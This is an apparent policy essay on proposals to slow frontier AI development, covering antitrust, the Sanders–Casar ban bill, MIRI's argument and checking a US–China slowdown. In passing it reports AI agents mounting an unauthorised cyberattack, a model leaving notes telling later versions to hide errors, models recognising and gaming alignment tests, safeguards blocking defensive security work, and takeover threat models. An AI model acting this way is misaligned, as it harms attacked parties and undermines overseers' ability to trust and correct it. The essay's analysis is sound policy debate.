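In a letter reviewing a planned collaboration, the Justice Department would tell the companies whether it intended to sue, but the letter would not bind private plaintiffs. Only Congress can create a real antitrust exemption. Lawfare argues that fear of an investigation alone can deter companies from useful cooperation, and suggests that Congress copy the exemption it already gives to companies that share information about cyber threats.

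On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite the employees' statement from July. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

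The case looks weak on its facts. Praising an essay is not an agreement, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required complaints to contain facts that plausibly suggest one. The companies also kept releasing models. But a losing defendant can owe triple damages, so even a weak case may discourage companies from making a real agreement later.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that promote technical progress. To qualify for the exemption, companies have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable and that competition survives. A pacing agreement might qualify if the danger were well documented and no milder measure would work.

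In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects incumbents. He thinks carefully structured talks about common safety standards may be lawful if they do not hinder new entrants. The European Commission's general guidelines on standards similarly favour those that anyone can help write and nobody has to adopt.

Amodei wants a waiver from Washington, but *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) says Europe "has nobody to ask". This is largely true. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, though the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. The EU's antitrust chief seems unlikely to encourage a joint slowdown, because she believes competition reduces the risks of AI, as *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*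 (Perlman, 2026) reported in September.

An agreement to limit safety improvements can also break the law. Clubic reports that the Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford of Notre Dame Law School warns that AI developers would risk similar accusations if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. A common standard should therefore be a minimum that any company is free to exceed.

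### Starting without an exemption

In a September statement that The Free Press Journal quotes, Altman says that OpenAI needs neither an exemption nor legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He says OpenAI already writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to improve a model's capabilities significantly, and he hopes other developers will build on the practice. He accepts that such work slows progress but thinks it is worth doing anyway. He most clearly wants government help with international coordination.

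OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, likewise saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety. He said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

Altman is right about a lot of this, since each developer can write safety cases, admit evaluators, delay a risky run and publish what it learned without asking a competitor. But these measures leave the incentive to race in place, because a company that takes more care still can't be sure that anyone else will. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether others had comparable standards. Companies can solve part of that problem by letting evaluators publish findings about each of them separately. An agreed limit on speed would still need a law or an exemption.

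### Is pacing a cartel?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using the exemption as a pretext to build a cartel, Clubic reports. The American Conservative develops the charge, arguing mainly that rules for frontier AI would burden new companies most, because only rich incumbents could afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. Sacks also predicts that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would leave models waiting in long queues.

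The burden on small start-ups is easy to exaggerate. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on AI over three years. The objection is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier, which, as Tech Trenches points out, would face the same testing and waiting periods as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. Queues are a reason to fund the agency properly. Fortune (2026) replies to Sacks that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

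The American Conservative also sees a financial motive. AI companies spend heavily because they fear that rivals will overtake them, and OpenAI's losses kept growing in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. An agreement to slow down would let all of them spend less. This is plausible, and a company could have this motive and still sincerely worry about safety. So far Anthropic has described its delays as a transfer of staff to other work and has not mentioned savings. A limit on training would also still let companies compete on the price of existing models. If prices rose across the industry after an agreement, that would be good evidence for the critics.

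The historical comparisons are less convincing. One is with Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, whose plan for trade associations helped to inspire the price-supporting National Recovery Administration of the 1930s. Another is with American railways that lobbied for published rates so that no member of their cartel could secretly offer discounts. In this account, embedded evaluators would likewise catch developers that broke their agreement. They could, but inspection makes any agreement easier to keep, including an arms treaty, and whether an agreement does harm depends on what it restricts.

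Critics also suspect that the real target is open models, which anyone can download and run cheaply, including the Chinese ones that undercut Anthropic and OpenAI. The American Conservative adds that Hugging Face had to use the open model GLM to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards blocked the work. That is a fair criticism of badly aimed safeguards, and it supports giving defenders better access to models, which is compatible with slower development.

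Shared safety thresholds could also unintentionally exclude competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a threshold influences when a rival's model may reach the market. It adds that large technology companies own stakes in several of the developers, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is a shareholder in Anthropic. The obvious remedy is to keep developers from controlling the body that sets the threshold.

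Tech Trenches finds it telling that each of Anthropic's warnings coincided with a product launch or a financing event, though its author admits he cannot prove that anyone planned it. But companies release models almost every week, so nearly any essay will appear close to a launch. A better test is what Anthropic asks for in private. The narrow draft bill it took to Congress in October contained no limit on the pace of AI development. A company seeking a legal cartel would presumably have included one. The draft better supports a different criticism, that Anthropic asks for less in private than in public.

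The objection that a pacing agreement would act as a cartel is a good argument against letting developers write and run their own agreement, but a weaker one against pacing under law. An independent body could set the limit, publish the safety condition for lifting it, and admit any developer on the same terms. If each developer could escape the limit by meeting the condition, a cartel would gain little from the agreement, because a member with better safeguards could move ahead of the others.

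## Two rejections of pacing: no slowdown, and a ban

Some critics would reject a limit on the pace of development even if an independent body ran it fairly. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, oppose any slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a ban on superintelligence, because they think developing it more slowly could still end in disaster.

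### The case for full speed

Trump mostly argues from rivalry. At the UN General Assembly in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Trump responded similarly to Amodei's first essay. Official policy is consistent with Trump's position. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes measures against national security risks, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

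Even a short delay is risky if the winner takes everything. But a large lead reduces that risk, and Trump also says the United States leads "by a lot". Amodei cites the same lead as a reason the country has time to take precautions.

Huang leaves the decision to each company. If a company isn't confident that a product is safe, he told an audience at the Dreamforce conference, "then don't release it", ITPro reports. Mark Zuckerberg, who thinks customers will punish careless developers, likewise doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. Their approach has real advantages. A company knows its own models better than any regulator does, and it can hold back one bad model while everyone else carries on. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-6.1 Astra. (Nvidia sells the chips, so a slowdown would probably cost Huang money, but that doesn't make him wrong.)

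Even if applied perfectly, Huang's rule would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model behind it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that the feared systems are near. He argues that language models learn mostly from text and so lack a good internal model of the physical world, which they would need in order to plan. Human-level AI will therefore require a different design. He has also argued that their errors compound. If each token has an independent chance e of sending an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens comes out right with probability

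(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 1,000-token answer succeeds 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never does. If these models work this way, slowing their development delays useful tools to prevent a danger the models can't create.

The formula has not held up well. Some transcripts from the July attack ran to millions of tokens with the agents still pursuing their plans, because a model that notices a mistake can often correct it. LeCun may still be right that the models lack something important, and their poor research taste fits his view. But the July agents did not need human-level intelligence to break into a company. His argument works better against fears of imminent superintelligence than against Amodei's fear of a larger swarm.

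### What a delay would cost

Amodei provides much of the argument about lost benefits himself. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. Suppose a year's slowdown delayed a cure by a year and so cost 10 million lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the slowdown would break even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by

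10 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.12 percentage points.

That is a low bar for anyone who thinks the danger is substantial. Counting other diseases would raise it, while counting future generations would lower it. Slowing AI development by a year would not necessarily delay a cure by a year, since clinical trials take years however fast AI advances, and doctors could keep adopting existing models in the meantime. But the calculation supports a delay only if the delay reduces the risk. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially because governments might regulate badly. They want any measure to have few downsides even if the feared risks never appear.

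Another argument against a slowdown is that it could help attackers, because criminals could still use stolen models or ones that anyone can download. If downloadable models are six months behind the frontier and keep advancing at full speed while the frontier moves at half speed for six months, the gap shrinks to three months' worth of progress, and defenders lose half their head start. This is a good reason to exempt defensive security work and give defenders early access to new models. It is a weaker argument against pacing as a whole, because makers of downloadable models often learn from frontier ones and would probably slow down somewhat too.

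Critics of pacing also fear concentrated power. Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who called the regulator a single point of failure, repeats the charge that incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. Fist and colleagues partly share this worry and want to avoid any regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. Sanders has the same fear, but he concludes that the government should stop the "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" to whom he says humanity's future cannot be left. Developing AI at full speed can also concentrate power, since few companies can afford the largest training runs.

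### Could lawsuits replace a speed limit?

If each company decides for itself whether to slow down, the threat of lawsuits has to deter it from taking undue risks. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat is too weak when the potential harm exceeds the company's value.

In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed, as a partial remedy, that courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company was also risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. Suppose an escaped agent does $10 million of damage, and the same carelessness carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The court would add the expected loss from that disaster, $1 billion, to the damages for the accident. The company would pay for the risk while it still could, and its rivals would see that they could face similar penalties.

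That would make liability a much better substitute for regulation, but the court would have to estimate the 1-in-10,000 chance, which regulators also find hard. The award in this example is also 100 times the actual damage. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the damage would be constitutional. Cases also take years, so a developer may train several new generations of models before a court rules on the first.

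### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the ban bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The details below come from The Standard, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

| | Ban | Pause |
|---|---|---|
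| Covers | Superintelligence, and systems with "precursor characteristics" | AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust yearly |
| Forbids | Developing, deploying, owning, distributing or funding it | Training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems, and deploying unreleased ones |
| Lasts | Permanently | Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has set safety rules |

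The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill narrowed during September. Their summary from before the bill's introduction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. That wording might have outlawed a system that was only as good as people at many office jobs. By 23 September the sponsors were describing superintelligence as AI that exceeds people across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI that could destroy or disempower humanity.

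"Most domains" is still hard to apply, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* also raises this problem. If a regulator listed 20 fields and a model beat people in 11, the ban would apply. If the regulator added three fields in which people were ahead, the same model would be legal.

The precursor characteristics could have a more immediate effect. Roll Call reports that they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify one's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. On a plain reading, some existing models already qualify. OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July, and GPT-5.6 Sol left notes advising later versions of itself to hide errors. The department would supervise the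 removal of dangerous capabilities, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove the capacity for deception. The bill might apply to products already on sale, although Casar says it would not pause all AI systems and he welcomes AI's potential for medicine.

The pause's prohibition on modifying covered systems, taken literally, would stop a developer from retraining a model to cheat less. Researchers could still study existing models, but the pause would be safer with an exception for supervised safety fixes.

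Once the pause ended, developers would have to submit a plan before building an advanced system and get approval before deploying it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Decision-makers who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets.

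### The sponsors' argument and their allies

Sanders argues that if AI companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, letting them build something more advanced is irresponsible. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" if its technology outran its ability to operate safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments. That is too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August. But each chose what to stop and when to restart, and Anthropic had dropped its pledge by then. Casar says that relying on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

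Some AI employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

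The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The day after the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, though it would still face Trump's veto.

Before the sponsors proposed their ban, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Its signatories included Prince Harry, Meghan and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, according to a Forbes headline cited in *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article. Unlike the bill's permanent ban, this one could end, but the statement didn't say who would decide when scientists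 had reached a consensus.

### Why MIRI thinks no pace is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the full argument for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

1. Engineers do not design a modern AI's aims. They emerge in training, and nobody can read them from the finished network.
2. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training. The system is therefore unlikely to end up with exactly the aims its developers wanted.
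3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch the system off. A system far more capable than humanity would act on this and win.
4. Developers cannot practise on the dangerous case. Everything they learn comes from systems too weak to take over, and the first failure with a stronger one may be the last.

The fourth step is the main reason MIRI rejects pacing. A slower approach lets researchers study more weak systems, but a weak system that cannot win has good reason to cooperate, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do once it could win. MIRI therefore wants an international halt until researchers understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time.

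The second and fourth steps are also the easiest to dispute. Aims that differ slightly from the intended ones need not be lethal, and methods developed on weaker models may carry over to stronger ones. Chen and colleagues found that their alignment fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging, though those models were still small. Alex Mallen pointed out that current systems also show little sign of pursuing long-term aims, but MIRI never expected weak systems to reveal such aims. This makes MIRI's position hard to test before testing becomes fatal, though it may still be true.

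### False assurance

People who want development to stop often distrust evaluators and waiting periods more than they distrust having no rules. They fear that officials and the public will think an approved model is safe when nobody knows whether it is.

Suppose 30% of new frontier models are seriously misaligned. A well-aligned model passes an alignment test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 80% of the time because it usually recognises the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

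(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

The test has barely changed the odds, but the company now has a certificate. A failed test would raise the chance to 63%.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project call the likely result "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture", Common Dreams reports. A waiting period adds another problem because it normally ends on a set date, and a deceptive model can behave well for 90 days.

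The evaluators' record so far doesn't support this fear very well. METR's reports on the July attack and on Anthropic's research speed made people more worried, and METR has repeatedly listed what it could not check. A law that treats a passed test as permission is the greater danger. Officials could reduce that danger by treating a failed test as grounds to stop and a passed one as only a small part of the evidence.

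### Where the three views part

The disagreement is partly about how likely people are to lose control of AI, but it is also about how quickly extra time reduces that risk. Let p be the chance of catastrophe with no delay, and a the chance that researchers solve alignment in any given year of delay. After t years of delay, the remaining risk is

p × (1 − a)ᵗ.

The numbers below are invented to show how each view could be reasonable on its own assumptions.

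| | Risk with no delay | Chance of solving alignment each year | Risk after two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.2% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Pacing | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Ban | 90% | 2% | 86% |

By the earlier arithmetic, a two-year delay leads to 20 million deaths, so it must remove about 0.24 percentage points of risk to save as many lives as it loses. In the first row it removes 0.15 points, so it isn't worth it. In the second it removes 7.5, so it is well worth it. In the third it removes nearly 4, so two years are better than no delay, but nobody who believed those numbers would go ahead afterward. Someone who moves from the second row to the third has mostly lost confidence in alignment research, so evidence about how fast that research succeeds on hard problems could change more minds than another incident.

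The three views also differ on whether anyone would recognise the danger in time. Huang assumes that a company will know when it should be unsure. Amodei relies on outsiders and capability thresholds to catch what the company misses, while MIRI thinks the decisive warning may never come. The July attack counts most against Huang's view, because OpenAI was confident enough to restart its evaluations the day before the agents made contact again. It gives Amodei's view some support, since the earlier message boards had left traces for two months, but it doesn't show whether a much more capable model would leave any.

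Opponents of a slowdown also expect a temporary halt to last longer than intended. The pause in the Sanders–Casar ban bill could do so because it ends only when a new department is fully staffed. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but senators who wanted to weaken it blocked the first nominee for director, and it had no director until January 2012. The same tactic would prolong the pause, as would a president who disliked the department and left its posts empty.

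Some halts do end on time. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments. They met in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. But they knew how to contain bacteria, and MIRI would say that nobody knows how to do the same for superintelligence.

Supporters of a ban have the opposite worry, that limits will loosen over time. TechRadar notes that OpenAI wants its intelligence limits to rise as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent prohibition. If a limit can rise once the evidence is good enough, there will be commercial pressure to raise it whenever the evidence falls just short.

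### Would Amodei support a pause that included everybody?

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not do so safely.

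The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves out a relevant party. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to answer a request from the blogger Scott Alexander. If Amodei thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable if and only if it included all relevant parties, he should say so. thezvi presumes that Amodei would oppose even that pause, and in that case wants him to say that his other two reasons are enough to reject it.

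It is fair to ask whether Amodei would accept a universal pause, because his answer would show how much of the disagreement is about rivals. If he would, he and MIRI differ mainly over whether such a pause is achievable, and both should want better ways to check compliance. If he would not, his case for continuing depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely, since the benefits alone would hardly justify a serious risk of extinction. His promise to stop depends on the same belief, and he has not said what evidence would change his mind.

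## China and the checking of an international slowdown

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is mostly about China, and many opponents of a slowdown share it. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, China could catch up or take the lead, and the most capable models would then come from companies that no American evaluator can enter. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the American lead and on whether anyone could check a Chinese promise to slow down too.

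### How large is the lead?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

People often confuse the gap between American and Chinese models with the smaller gap between open and closed models, which Epoch put at about three months in October 2025. Most leading Chinese models are open, but American companies also release open models, and some Chinese companies keep their best ones closed. Epoch's figure therefore doesn't show that China is three months behind.

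Both estimates compare published models, so they probably understate the American lead. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months in 2026, and a Chinese developer that released a model as soon as it was ready would have looked about four months closer than it was. Chinese developers may hold models back too, however. An average over many benchmarks can also hide a wider gap in a dangerous skill. When the US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

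Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A seven-month gap is consistent with both claims.

### How much of the lead would a slowdown use up?

If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. If every American developer accepted a six-week delay like Anthropic's, a seven-month lead would shrink by about a fifth. The delay of about two months that the AI Futures Project estimates for a 60-to-90-day waiting period would shrink it by less than a third. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would put China at least five months ahead.

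This changes if Chinese developers depend on copying. They can learn from published American research or train their own models on American models' answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how much the companies gained.

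Let c be the share of a follower's progress that comes from copying and slows in step with the leader. If the leader runs at a fraction r of its normal speed, the follower runs at (1 − c) + cr. The gap then closes by (1 − c)(1 − r) months each month, so the lead lasts

L / [(1 − c)(1 − r)]

months. The table shows the result for a lead of seven months.

| American pace | No copying | Half of Chinese progress from copying |
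|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 7 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 56 months |

The right-hand column is too optimistic at first, because a follower seven months behind still has seven months of existing American work to copy. Copying can help it catch up but not overtake. A follower that owed half its progress to copying could catch up quickly, but would then advance at half speed, no faster than an American industry also slowed to half speed.

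The China objection is therefore weak against a delay of weeks or a few months, but strong against a delay of a year or more by the United States alone. Even a short delay uses up part of a lead that developers could otherwise use later, when a dangerous model may be closer. Better security would help whatever the pace of development, because the lead would disappear at once if someone stole the leading model's weights.

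### Chips, and why Beijing distrusts the proposal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These export controls slow the part of Chinese progress that doesn't come from copying, which helps preserve the American lead that a slowdown would reduce. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy, and it requires a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

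Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule against this. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

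In his November essay, Amodei supports both coordinating with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls". In September he presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead. The state-run newspaper Global Times sees preserving that lead as the proposal's real purpose. In a passage Alberto quotes, it describes the proposal as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and shut China out of global AI governance.

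The newspaper is right that a joint slowdown on these terms would tend to preserve the present ranking, because China would accept a limit while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. But the accusation doesn't fit a slowdown by American companies alone, which would help China catch up. Washington could make a joint limit more attractive to China by offering to relax some chip controls in return for inspections, but this could strengthen a rival that might later leave the agreement.

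According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also argued that more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right about self-sufficiency, more curbs would also make a future agreement harder to check, because inspectors could no longer count China's chips from the sales records of a few foreign suppliers.

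### What the two governments have agreed

According to Fudan University, talks between the US and China on AI grew out of a meeting of the two presidents in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. The Trump administration held its first round in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that round.

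After the summit later that month, the governments published almost identical terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for "SI incidents" and another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", referred to "AI incidents" and scheduled the next exchange "in November 2026". A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the Chinese text. Neither government mentioned a limit on the pace of development.

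Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would fit Gilad Abiri's argument in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

Nobody has said publicly what would count as an incident. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report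 such incidents. The United States has state laws on incident reporting but no federal one. In July, the U.S. government could have warned China about OpenAI's agents only after OpenAI or Hugging Face had told it about them.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

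United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an agent built in one country attacked a hospital in the other. It would do little to enforce a slowdown, because it would carry only what each government chose to report.

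### Five ways to check

A limit on pace would need evidence of compliance that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty. A rule about large training runs is the obvious candidate for a first agreement because such runs are the easiest to detect.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Declared chips that have gone missing or moved | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip is computing | Sales records exist, and location software is new and optional |
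| Monitoring data centres and power | Large new sites and big changes in electricity use | Small or disguised sites, and the purpose of the work | In use today |
| Verifying computations | False records of what monitored chips did | Chips outside the monitoring | Mostly research |
| On-site inspectors | Undeclared equipment and gaps in the records | Sites they don't know about, and deleted files | Possible soon after an agreement |
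| Protecting informants | Secret projects and deliberate deception | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Partial in the United States, and much harder in China |

A handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start by counting the chips that leave the factories and compare the total with a register of where the chips are. Smuggling shows how incomplete today's records are. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

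A chip can help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Nvidia revealed optional location software in December 2025, but Beijing would be reluctant to rely on it. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking features and "back doors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied.

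Satellite images can show where large data centres are, from their buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

To check an international slowdown, inspectors need records of developers' computation. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data used in between. An inspector would pick a stretch of training at random, repeat it on trusted chips and check that it leads from one saved copy to the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes a system that combines security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and information from staff. The separate devices matter because China has little reason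 to trust a monitor inside an American chip. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work this way, but they note that many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. Governments can hide more than companies can, and even for companies, Brundage and colleagues expected audits that could catch cheating no earlier than late 2027.

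Informants may be the best defence against sites that no inspector knows about. In 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. An AI agreement could let staff speak to inspectors in private and provide asylum for those who report violations. A Chinese engineer who did so would still be taking an enormous risk, and might also endanger family members who couldn't leave.

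### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors checked the lists. The two sides then destroyed 2,692 missiles between them by mid-1991.

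Inspectors could also name a listed site to visit, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, around the clock, for 13 years.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans set up an X-ray machine at the gate to examine part of each large missile container leaving the plant. This let them tell the two missiles apart without learning the rest of the design. AI inspectors similarly need to establish what a computation was without learning the developer's trade secrets.

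Guarding a factory gate would also work for chips, which are physical objects made in a few plants. But the missile treaty had two advantages that a pacing agreement would lack. First, it banned a whole class of weapon, so a single banned missile would have proved a violation, whereas chips have many legitimate uses. Second, a missile is hard to hide in nine hours. A model with a trillion values, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move it elsewhere in under half an hour.

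The treaty negotiations began in 1981 and took six years, including more than a year when the Soviets refused to talk. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. An AI agreement would have to be negotiated much faster, and inspections would have to continue for as long as the limit lasted.

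### Small runs and better software

The figures below assume Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drawing about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training run | Operations | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in the open | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| Large, hidden | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 290 days | 14 megawatts |
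| Research experiment | 10²² | 100 | 3 days | 0.14 megawatts |

A cheat who hides a large training run by using fewer chips needs longer to finish it, which gives inspectors more time to find the site. If they have a 20% chance of finding it in any month, they have an 88% chance of finding it before a 290-day run ends.

Better algorithms shorten that time. After three years of efficiency gains at the rate seen since 2019, the hidden run would take only 17 days, and the chance of catching it in progress would fall to about 12%, though inspectors might still find the site during construction. Lowering the agreement's threshold to match these gains would add places to inspect.

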